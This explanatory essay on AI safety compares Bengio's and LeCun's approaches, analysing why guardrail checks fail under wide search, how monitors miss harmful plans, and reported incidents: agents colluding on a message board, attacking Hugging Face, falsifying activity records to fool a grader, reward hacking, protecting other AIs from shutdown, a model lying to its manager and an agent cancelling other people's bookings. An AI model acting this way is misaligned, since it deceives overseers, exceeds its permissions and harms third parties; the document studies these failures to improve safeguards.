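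Thieves and insiders can still take the weights, and a competitor can train a similar model. LawZero faces the second problem with its own design. Bengio and colleagues have published the theory, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to release the software that converts the training data. Anyone with enough money could then try to build a Predictor and set whatever access rules they liked. For now, the main obstacle is the cost of training at full scale.

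Data may be a stronger barrier for models of particular industrial systems. Tran notes that no amount of computing power can replace the operating records of a jet engine or a chemical plant. If the town keeps its water plant's sensor records private, an accurate model of the plant becomes much harder to build. This reliance on data also weakens controls between countries. Tran cites a warning from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American export controls restrict chips but not the industrial data that China's factories produce.

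### Contracts

A developer can forbid customers from building agents with a model, or require them to keep the guardrail check switched on. If a customer breaks these terms, the developer has grounds to cut off its access and sue for damages, which should deter companies with money and a reputation to lose.

The developer first has to discover the breach, and it may see nothing unusual if the planner runs on the customer's own computer. If a customer builds a product on the model and sells it to others, the contract doesn't bind those buyers unless the developer required the customer to pass the terms on. Licences for open weights have the same weaknesses, and the developer can't cut off a user who breaks them. Neither contracts nor licences will deter someone who is prepared to poison a town.

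### Legal duties on whoever assembles the agent

A law can apply to a builder who has not signed any agreement. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for complete AI systems, and attaching a planner falls mostly under the rules for systems.

The rules for models apply to the model's provider. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A planner written in ordinary code needs no training, so adding one would not make someone a provider. Assran and colleagues did train an extra network, but they used 62 hours of video, compared with a million for the original model, which would almost certainly leave them far below the threshold. V-JEPA 2 might not even be a general-purpose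 model under the guidelines, whose criteria include the ability to generate language, images or video.

The Act's rules for AI systems can apply even if nobody retrains the model. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the other components. Whoever develops the system and puts it into service under their own name is its provider, even if they built it for their own use. Whether the heaviest duties apply depends on the system's purpose. The Act lists safety components in the water supply as high-risk, so an engineer whose planner controlled disinfection would probably need risk management, logging, human oversight and evidence of accuracy.

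Those duties are not in force yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A planner that searches for flaws in other people's software is not on the high-risk list. Its owner commits a crime if he uses it to break in, but he has few duties under the Act when he assembles it. The Act also exempts systems built only for military purposes, although one of Tran's main concerns is drones that could use a world model to navigate without GPS.

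Tran finds that oversight in the United States is a patchwork. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its risk profile for generative AI mainly with language models in mind. The Defense Department's manual on testing AI systems does not cover whether the simulated world a system trained in is trustworthy. Regulators of aviation, medical devices and nuclear power each cover part of the rest.

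Tran expects that flaws in world models may often show up only in use, which could push regulators towards monitoring, recalls and liability. Bengio also suggests liability as a way to make companies invest in safety. Liability should work on the engineer at the water plant, who has an employer and insurance, but it won't do much about the stranger, whom the authorities may never find and who probably couldn't pay for the damage.

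### Who should control access

Each of these measures gives power to whoever administers it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control. He therefore doesn't want any one company or government to be in charge of the most advanced systems.

Bengio instead proposes a treaty under which countries that develop advanced AI would agree to do it safely, to share the benefits, and not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. A group of perhaps ten governments could fund the most advanced systems, possibly with companies doing some of the work, and decide together how to use them. If one member tried to take over, the others could stop it. Bengio would start with democracies and eventually include the whole world.

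Wiblin objected that such a group could oppress everyone else, and that its leaders could turn on their own people. A company, unlike a government, at least has no army. Bengio replied that the treaty would need to state its mission and the members' commitments clearly, but admitted there was no guarantee it would work. He also wants more research on how countries that don't trust each other could verify compliance, perhaps through changes to software or hardware.

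The treaty addresses the danger of one actor controlling the most powerful AI. Verification might well detect a secret training run that fills a data centre, but it would probably miss someone connecting a planner to an existing model on a single graphics card. Bengio's coalition would therefore still need domestic laws and some of the access measures above.

The Scientist AI guardrail could help a little here. The harms that Bengio and colleagues say it might be set to prevent include a large concentration of economic, computational or political resources in one actor, either the AI or a third party. A guardrail with this setting should block a user's request for help seizing power, but it offers no protection against the people who run the system, because they choose its settings.

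### The case for open models

LeCun worries about concentrated power too, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he has argued for years that these must be as diverse as a free press. If a few companies in America and China owned the only good models, they would have far too much influence over what everyone else reads and thinks. Open models let other countries and smaller companies build assistants for their own languages and values. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he considered this concentration a much bigger danger than any other.

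Openness also has practical benefits. Assran and colleagues could compare their system with Octo and Cosmos because the developers of both had released the weights. Outsiders can examine an open model for faults without first asking the company that profits from it. A town could run an open model on its own computers without sending its plant's records to an AI company.

These are strong reasons not to restrict every capable model, but they don't settle what to do about the stranger, who benefits from an open world model as much as the town does. LeCun expects people's own AI systems to protect them from other people's. That is plausible for persuasion or spam, which a good assistant could filter. But the town's AI can't replace an old pump overnight, even if it finds the weakness before the stranger does.

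Critics of restriction also say that it doesn't last. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds for dangerous skills, the developer of a closed model can keep a new skill from the public for about four months before an open model offers something similar. Withholding it for longer would require the developers of open models, some of them in other countries, to withhold it too.

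A four-month delay may still be useful. If trusted defenders get a model like Astra first, they can use it to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers have anything comparable. The delay helps a water plant much less if it needs years to replace its control system.

The estimate also describes leading general models, so it may be a poor guide to specialised ones. A company that trained a model on its own chemical plants might stay ahead for years, because nobody else has the data. Meta published V-JEPA 2, so defenders got no head start.

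## Whether a planner's safeguards can be more reliable than the model they use

In LeCun's design, most of the safety effort goes into the planner's costs and constraints. Every learned model makes some errors, and heavier penalties, tighter limits and a check on the finished plan may not make up for them. At the water plant, the penalty and the check both failed because they relied on the same mistaken estimate. A planner that compares thousands of plans, rather than the two compared there, is more likely to come across the model's mistakes, and it tends to choose plans that those mistakes make look better than they are.

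### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because an option can have the highest estimate either by being good or by being overestimated.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. The expected gap grows to about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate. A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so that plan tends to cost more than the model predicts.

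The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their simulation results. A planner is therefore most exposed to this effect when many plans are about equally good, because the model's errors then determine which one it chooses.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the standard case, the true values vary around an average *m* with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ². Then

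adjusted estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

If the errors are as large as the real differences between options, the correction moves every estimate halfway back to the average, which gives the decision maker a realistic idea of what to expect. But if all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction doesn't change their order, and the planner picks the same plan. The correction changes the choice only when the designers know that some estimates are less reliable than others, which requires them to learn more about the model.

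### Planners that exploit trained world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, looked for this effect in three published world models. Their main planner used the same kind of search as the V-JEPA 2 robot, with 300 action sequences in each round. The researchers ran each round's plan in a simulator to compare the predicted result with the actual one.

In one task, the planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. Its plans succeeded on 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, but on only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the model kept rating the plans higher. Within 30 rounds, the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them because it had replaced the working plan with one that the model wrongly rated higher.

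Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved earlier in its search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

In the door task, the model's predicted cost was almost useless for telling failures from successes, scoring 0.51 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped in that task, but did not change the failure rate in another, where a robot arm moved a cube. The individual actions in the cube task were ordinary, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

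The researchers traced the failures in the door task to errors in the training data, where some recorded positions did not match the video frames. Fine-tuning the model on corrected data raised success to 82%. Adding a term to the planner's cost function, without changing the model, raised success to 76%. Across the models the researchers studied, the extra term increased planning time by at most about 3%.

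This is good evidence that work on the planner can make up for much of a model's weakness. But the new penalty term relies on a second learned model. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. The term penalizes a plan if its actions don't match the ones the network infers. The network learned from the same recordings as the world model, but its errors were different enough from the world model's that it caught many of the bad plans.

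*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from how they rank in reality. If a planner may choose any policy, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality or rates them all the same. The paper proves a similar result for smaller sets of policies that include a continuous range. Limiting the planner to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either.

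The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies may differ by a trivial amount and the planner may never find them. The paper therefore defines a version that ignores small differences and derives a planning horizon within which larger reversals cannot occur. A short horizon helps because errors build up from one predicted step to the next. LeCun's planner can use a short horizon and rely on the critic to evaluate what comes later, but the critic's estimates are also learned.

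Another result in the paper is that whenever a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong cost function would also reverse them in a system with a perfect model. So even if designers get the cost function exactly right, a wrong model can make the system behave as if the cost function were badly specified.

### How many harmful plans get past a check

A guardrail check has the same problem with search. Suppose a planner tries *n* harmful plans, and the check wrongly passes each with probability *q*. If the errors on different plans are independent, then

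chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses 1,000 harmful plans and invented error rates.

| Safeguard | Chance that at least one harmful plan passes |
|---|---|
| One check that wrongly passes 0.2% | 86% |
| One check that wrongly passes 0.1% | 63% |
| Two checks that each wrongly pass 0.2%, with independent errors | 0.4% |
| Two checks that each wrongly pass 0.2%, with identical errors | 86% |

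Halving the error rate of a single check helps little. To get the overall chance of failure down to 1%, the designers would have to cut that error rate to one in 100,000. An independent second check does better than that even if neither check is especially good, but one that repeats the first check's errors adds nothing.

Real checks fall between these extremes, and a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If the second check passes 10% of the harmful plans that the first misses, the chance rises from 0.4% to 18%. If it passes half of them, the chance is 63%, the same as for a single check with half the first one's error rate. Two checks that take their risk estimates from the same world model are likely to overlap heavily, even if their thresholds and code differ.

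The formula also assumes that the check's errors on different plans are independent. Many of the plans in a search are close variants of each other, and a check that misjudges one will probably misjudge the rest. If the 1,000 plans came in 50 families of 20 and the check was right or wrong about a whole family at once, the chance of any passing would be only about 10%. But once a planner has found a family that the check wrongly passes, it can pick the plan it rates best from that family.

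A harmful plan that passes the check does damage only if the planner also selects it. At the plant, the planner seems likely to select a plan that skips disinfection, because doing so saves money.

### Penalising uncertainty

One response to the optimizer's curse is to make the planner avoid plans that the model knows little about. A common method is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The planner then minimises

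average predicted cost + λ × disagreement

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose five models estimate the risk of unsafe water for two new plans. For plan X, the estimates are 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.6%. For plan Y, four models give 0.1% and one gives 1.6%. Plan Y looks safer on average, at 0.4% against 0.5%. If the planner adds one standard deviation to each average, plan X comes to about 0.56% and plan Y to 1%, so it ranks plan X as safer. The 1.6% estimate may reflect something about plan Y that the other four models don't account for.

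A penalty for disagreement between models only works if the models disagree where they are wrong. If nobody has recorded the resistant organism in the town's water, all five models may put the risk at 0.1%, and the planner will apply no penalty even if the true risk is much higher. The uncertainty estimate has to be calibrated so that large errors are rare where it is low.

Even good calibration on average may not be enough, because a planner does not choose at random from all the plans it considers. Suppose the system gives an upper limit for the risk of each of 1,000 plans, and the limit is too low for only 50 of them, which makes it 95% reliable. If only 40 plans have a limit below 1%, and 20 of those limits are too low, a planner that must stay below 1% and chooses at random among the 40 has a 50% chance of choosing a plan whose risk is higher than stated. Bengio's proposed agent, which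 would reject actions with uncertain risks, would need to be calibrated on the actions it selects.

Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new setting. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *DreamGuard* with a guardrail for language-model agents. DreamGuard is a small network that follows an agent's actions and estimates the risk that the next action will cause immediate harm and the risk that harm is building up over a series of steps. It stops the agent if the immediate risk or a combined score is too high.

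To set the thresholds, the researchers ran DreamGuard on safe examples, noted the highest score in each, and chose thresholds that only a small share of the examples would exceed. They trained and calibrated the system on the SafetyDrift benchmark, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (separate test set) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
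| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On the new benchmarks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs, and on AgentDojo its false-alarm rate was eight times as high as before. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the setting where a company will use the system. That should help with false alarms, because safe examples are enough to measure them. It gives the company much less information about missed harm, because the method sets its thresholds without unsafe examples.

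### Predictive guardrails on current agents

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results for guardrails that use a world model. They tested an agent that operates a computer and runs on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Before each action, a second language model acts as the world model: it predicts the immediate result and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists any safety rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and revises both the action and its overall plan.

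On the OS-Harm benchmark, the guardrail raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests whether instructions planted on web pages can hijack an agent, compliance rose from 55% to 98% and completion from 63% to 98%. Both probably rose because the explanations kept the agent on its task.

The evidence that *prediction* made the difference is weaker. Chen and colleagues argue that looking ahead matters most for harm that appears later, such as an upgrade that breaks other software. On OS-Harm's long-term tasks, compliance rose from 93.2% (41 of 44 tasks) to 100% with SafePred. It also reached 100% with a generic safety prompt, though the agent then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but this appears to be the figure for the whole benchmark.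 The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, one more than with no guardrail.

SafePred also did much worse when Lin and colleagues tested it, catching between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs on their four benchmarks. They were testing it as a competitor to their own system, and their measure differs from SafePred's compliance rate, which includes tasks in which the agent would have behaved well anyway. Still, if SafePred worked as generally as the original results suggest, it should have caught more of the unsafe runs.

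*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which part of the process fails. It compares agents with no predictions, agents that can ask for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions go through a predictive check that can veto them. After a veto, the agent must propose another action, which is checked again. The table gives scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style digital tasks.

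| Agent's model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice only | Safety, veto | Completion, no prediction | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Advice helped little, and two of the agents were slightly less safe with it. The agents asked for it in fewer than half of the tasks. When they did, they usually changed their next action, but seldom from an unsafe one to a safe one. The veto improved safety for all four agents, though GLM and GPT left more tasks unfinished with it. It also used over six times as many tokens as running the agent without predictions.

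The veto was less successful in a simulated household, where agents had to finish chores without creating hazards. The share of chores confirmed as safely completed rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models.

In these tests, the same model normally acted as both agent and predictor, which makes shared errors likely. Zhao and colleagues also gave the Qwen agent predictors from other developers. The veto raised the agent's safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made the predictions, so using another company's model did not improve the check here. The Qwen agent's score without any predictions varied by two points between experiments, so small differences mean little, and the researchers did not measure how often the models made the same mistakes.

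### Testing the predictions separately

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately. They gave seven models recorded runs that had been cut off partway and asked whether the next action or a later one would break a safety rule. Many models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the violations, which can easily happen when violations are rare. If 5 of 100 actions are dangerous and a model flags one of those 5 and nothing else, it is 96% accurate but misses four of the five dangerous actions.

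Several models also detected fewer violations when they had to look beyond the next action, although the decline was not always steady. This test was demanding because the models had to predict both what the agent would do next and whether it would be harmful. A planner that already has a full sequence of actions to evaluate would not have to predict them.

The researchers then tampered with the predictions to see whether the agents used their content. With the Qwen agent, they replaced the explanation for each decision with irrelevant text but left the yes-or-no risk judgement in place. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. The higher safety score doesn't show that the predictions were useless, because the check still blocked the same kinds of action even though the agent no longer received the reason.

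Reversing the judgement as well, so that the check passed what it should have blocked and vice versa, raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

The most informative variation replaced the model's prediction of the next step with the actual result, which the researchers got by first running each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. Knowing the next step exactly didn't help, because an action can pass every immediate check and still lead to a violation later. Better models may still help, but the result suggests that they need to predict further ahead more accurately.

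In some runs, a prediction seems to have made an agent less careful. After receiving a prediction of zero risk, one agent published material without checking further. In other runs, agents without predictions worked out the dangers themselves.

### Knowing when it is still possible to recover

A check that looks one step ahead can also step in too late. A car may be ten metres from a wall and not yet touching it, but already going too fast to stop. Control engineers deal with this by working out the set of safe states, from which at least one course of action avoids failure for good. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the idea to language-model agents. They define the safety value of a state as

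V(state) = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest future distance from failure

If V is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure. The guardrail therefore has to intervene while V is still positive, and it needs a fallback policy that can keep the system safe. Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback together, which also addresses situations where refusing to act is unsafe, such as in a moving car.

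In a simulated driving task with text descriptions of the road, the fallback policy reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version with direct access to the simulation's true state succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%. GPT-5, with little reasoning time and no special training, succeeded in 40%. In a small shopping test, where the agent had to get a cart under budget before checkout, the trained guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting points.

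The driving monitor correctly recognised only 56% of the actions after which the fallback would fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. They add that training requires a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many tasks lack. In their tests, they treated the simulated road as the real one. A company that trained a guardrail in an inaccurate simulator would build the simulator's mistakes into both the monitor and the fallback.

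### Stronger planners

These experiments put little pressure on the guardrails. Chen and colleagues had their agent propose one action at a time and assumed it was not malicious. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study could try again after a veto, which is a weak form of search. If an agent tries 20 harmful versions of an action and the check wrongly passes 0.2% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 4%. With 1,000 versions, the chance is 86%, as shown in the earlier table.

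A stronger planner may also learn what a check responds to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Safety*, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked, because they believed it would review their activity records. Some agents developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. The grader didn't review the records. If it had, an accurate world model would not have helped it much, because it would have had false information.

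Progress in AI should also improve the checks, since a better predictor may pass fewer harmful plans and predict further ahead. But to keep the odds the same, its error rate has to fall as fast as the number of harmful plans tried grows. A planner that tries 100,000 harmful plans against a check with a 0.002% error rate also has an 86% chance of getting at least one through. The experiments give no evidence that error rates will fall that fast, so good results with today's agents are weak evidence about agents that search a hundred times as widely.

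### Proofs that depend on the model

Guaranteed-safe AI is meant to avoid this race by replacing the fallible check with a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit, not that harm is impossible.

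Requiring proofs of safety would solve part of the search problem. A test samples some plans and may miss the harmful ones, but a proof can cover every plan the system is allowed to choose. Trying a million plans gives the planner no advantage if each one needs a valid proof. Another program can check the proof without trusting the planner.

However, the proof holds only relative to the model. Using the water plant's mistaken estimate of 0.5%, a verifier could produce a valid proof that plan B keeps the risk below 1%, even though the actual risk to the town was 5%. A proof can eliminate the checker's own errors but none of the errors that come from the model.

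Supporters can reply that the model need not give a single estimate. The designers could require a plan to be safe under every explanation that fits the data, including the one with the resistant organism. They could also monitor the plant for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a conservative default. Both measures are sensible, but there may be no useful plan that is safe under every possibility, and the verifier can still approve an unsafe plan if the model omits a possibility.

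The approach is most convincing for systems that engineers already understand well, such as a pump controller with a few dozen settings. It is much harder to see how anyone would write an adequate model of how a whole town might respond to a new policy. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a self-driving car's model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what will happen to a particular car as visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Engineers test a car under particular assumptions, and the car then has to detect when those assumptions no longer hold. Zou notes that today's world models often don't include such assumptions and limits. A verifier that worked only from the model would therefore not find them.

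### Safeguards that do not use the prediction

Some safeguards can be more reliable than the world model because they don't need it. *AI Safety* describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's places. It removed the person at the front of the list, and then couldn't reverse this. A world model might have warned that the removal would harm somebody, but the booking system could have prevented it by checking whether the agent was allowed to cancel that place. Such a check works equally well however many plans the agent tries, provided its code has no flaw.

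*AI Safety* proposes combining Scientist AI with controls that are "heterogeneous and partially independent". Before an agent installs a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would estimate the risk that the patch would interrupt an essential service. Other controls would check whether the agent has permission and has picked the right target. The surrounding software could then allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

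The word "partially" matters a lot here because overlap between checks quickly reduces their benefit. The paper argues for the combination but does not estimate how independent the controls would be. Independence requires more than using different models. If an agent can falsify the activity record, every check that relies on the record fails at once, even if ten companies built the checks. The paper therefore suggests a monitor that receives a copy of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so the agent can't alter what the monitor stores.

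At the water plant, an equivalent would be a chlorine sensor on the outgoing pipe that closes a valve when the level is too low. The sensor measures the water directly, so an error in the world model's 0.5% estimate doesn't affect it, which makes it a far better second check than another threshold on the same estimate. But if the danger is an organism that survives normal levels of chlorine, the sensor reading will be normal and the model's risk estimate will be low, so both checks will fail on the same night. A laboratory culture could find the organism, but the result might come a day after people had drunk the water.

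## Why the two camps divide the effort differently

Bengio and LeCun both accept that learned models make mistakes, but Bengio puts his effort into how the model learns and LeCun into what the planner minimises. They clashed over this in February 2026, after Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. In his reply, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, LeCun argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective.

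Bengio and LeCun agree that today's language models are unsafe. Bengio thinks the models have picked up goals that nobody chose, while LeCun thinks they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text".

The two camps divide the effort differently because they disagree about where dangerous goals come from, which failure matters most, whether engineers can fix faults as they appear, and what anyone will manage to build in time.

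### Where dangerous goals come from

Bengio gave his fullest diagnosis in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). He uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for the behaviour that training produces, without claiming that the systems are conscious.

A language model first learns to imitate human text, and picks up some of the writers' goals as it does. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely through trial and error. This teaches the model to reason, to complete tasks with software tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague target, and a model can get it by flattering the raters or withholding information from them. The model still behaves as if it were being rewarded after training ends.

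Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he worries about both imitation and reward training, though many people would put most of the blame on reward training. Wiblin had told him he was surprised to hear him stress imitation, when companies work so hard to turn models into proactive agents. Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. It is hard to see what reward this would earn, but protecting others like oneself is very human.

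An older experiment also points towards imitation, or at least away from agentic training. Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele* recalls a demonstration by Apollo Research at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Apollo had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a trader at a struggling firm and gave it a tip about a secret merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip, then told its manager that it hadn't known about the merger. GPT-4 was released before developers trained models heavily to act as agents, so it more likely learned this from human text or from training for approval. But the researchers had put it under a lot of pressure.

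LeCun treats an objective as something that designers write. But a model can learn a goal that differs from the written one, which is a difficulty for his view. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained in flawed environments nearly always developed ways to exploit them. Some found an exploit by chance, were rewarded and then used it more and more. According to IBM's researchers, this can happen even when the reward is correctly specified.

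LeCun reasonably argues that his planner uses the cost function its designers wrote every time it plans, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to train behavior and then removes it. But this argument doesn't cover the critic and the policy module, which learn from experience and could pick up something the designers never wrote.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on this dispute comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It gave agents running on these models 898 tasks in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The set included 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could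 leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied their software.

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examine what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn about the grader. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

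OpenAI searched its training records for the source of this behavior, which nobody had asked for. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time through an interface that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Cheating increased over the training runs that led to the attack. The research model had also been trained during the weeks when agents were using an earlier message board.

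This is strong evidence for Bengio's view that reward training can put a goal into a model before anyone deploys it. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) reports that he connects such cheating to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it the target. LeCun's claim that language models have no objectives looks weaker, because these agents pursued a passing grade for days. But they picked up that objective as a by-product of training, which LeCun wants to avoid by writing objectives into the design.

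The agents' cooperation is harder to explain. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own grade wouldn't do that unless it had little to lose. That was true of some volunteers, because recruiters on the board looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Bengio argues that agents with overlapping goals have good reason to communicate. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from training in which agents used an official tool for working together. Imitation of human loyalty could also explain it, and we can't tell from the attack which explanation is right.

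The findings about training come from OpenAI alone, because the outside researchers spent six days there and looked mainly at the week of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

Developers could train several versions of one model, leaving out a different stage of training each time, and give them all the same impossible tasks. If a version trained only to imitate text still looked for ways to cheat, that would be a reason to move effort into changing how models learn from text, as Bengio proposes. If the cheating disappeared once developers stopped rewarding it, it would be better to put the effort into writing and checking objectives.

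### Was it a failure of containment?

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, puts most of the blame on the people running the test. Its main criticism is that they did not monitor the agents closely enough or prepare for unauthorised activity.

The timeline supports this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the cyber tests but decided they didn't need to stop them. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the software server offline, and staff then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It first noticed something wrong on 19 July, nearly a week after the attack ended.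 OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it adds in its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

Better containment would very likely have protected Hugging Face, but weak containment doesn't explain why so many agents were trying to get out. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong post, criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, so one company's carelessness can't fully explain the problem.

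Even the hundredfold improvement may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would still be seven. This estimate is rough, because the agents recruited one another and a smaller group might never have got started. However, a single agent set up the main message board.

The attack is evidence about language-model agents trained by reinforcement, but it didn't test either of the proposed alternatives. A Scientist AI Predictor would never receive a reward for what its answers cause (the requirement of consequence invariance), so it shouldn't learn to cheat in this way, but nobody has trained one to find out. LeCun's planner would have a separate world model and a cost function that people could read, and OpenAI's agents had neither. If the planner's designers wrote "get a passing grade" as the task cost, it might find the same shortcuts, unless its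 guardrail objectives covered them.

### Hidden goals, badly written costs or misuse

Bengio worries most about hidden goals because they can defeat the tests meant to find them. He told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models can detect tests and behave differently during them. If a company used such a model to write the code for its successor, the model could leave a back door that helped later versions escape control. Bengio considers this the most dangerous bet the industry is making, and asks companies not to let an untrusted AI design the next one.

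LeCun's design is more exposed to badly written costs, and access control is aimed at misuse.

The July attack doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI had rewarded agents for getting a result, whether or not they got it in the intended way, which is a badly specified cost function. Through training, the agents developed a habit of getting results by unintended means, and they kept it in a new test. They were open about it in their private reasoning but tried to hide it from the grader. So a badly specified cost function and a hidden goal can be two stages of the same failure, and a designer who fixes only the cost function may leave the habit in place.

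The July attack happened during OpenAI's own test, so nobody had misused the models and checking users' identities wouldn't have helped. But the attack showed what a criminal might do with similar agents. OpenAI expects attackers to build their own versions and calls this a credible near-term threat.

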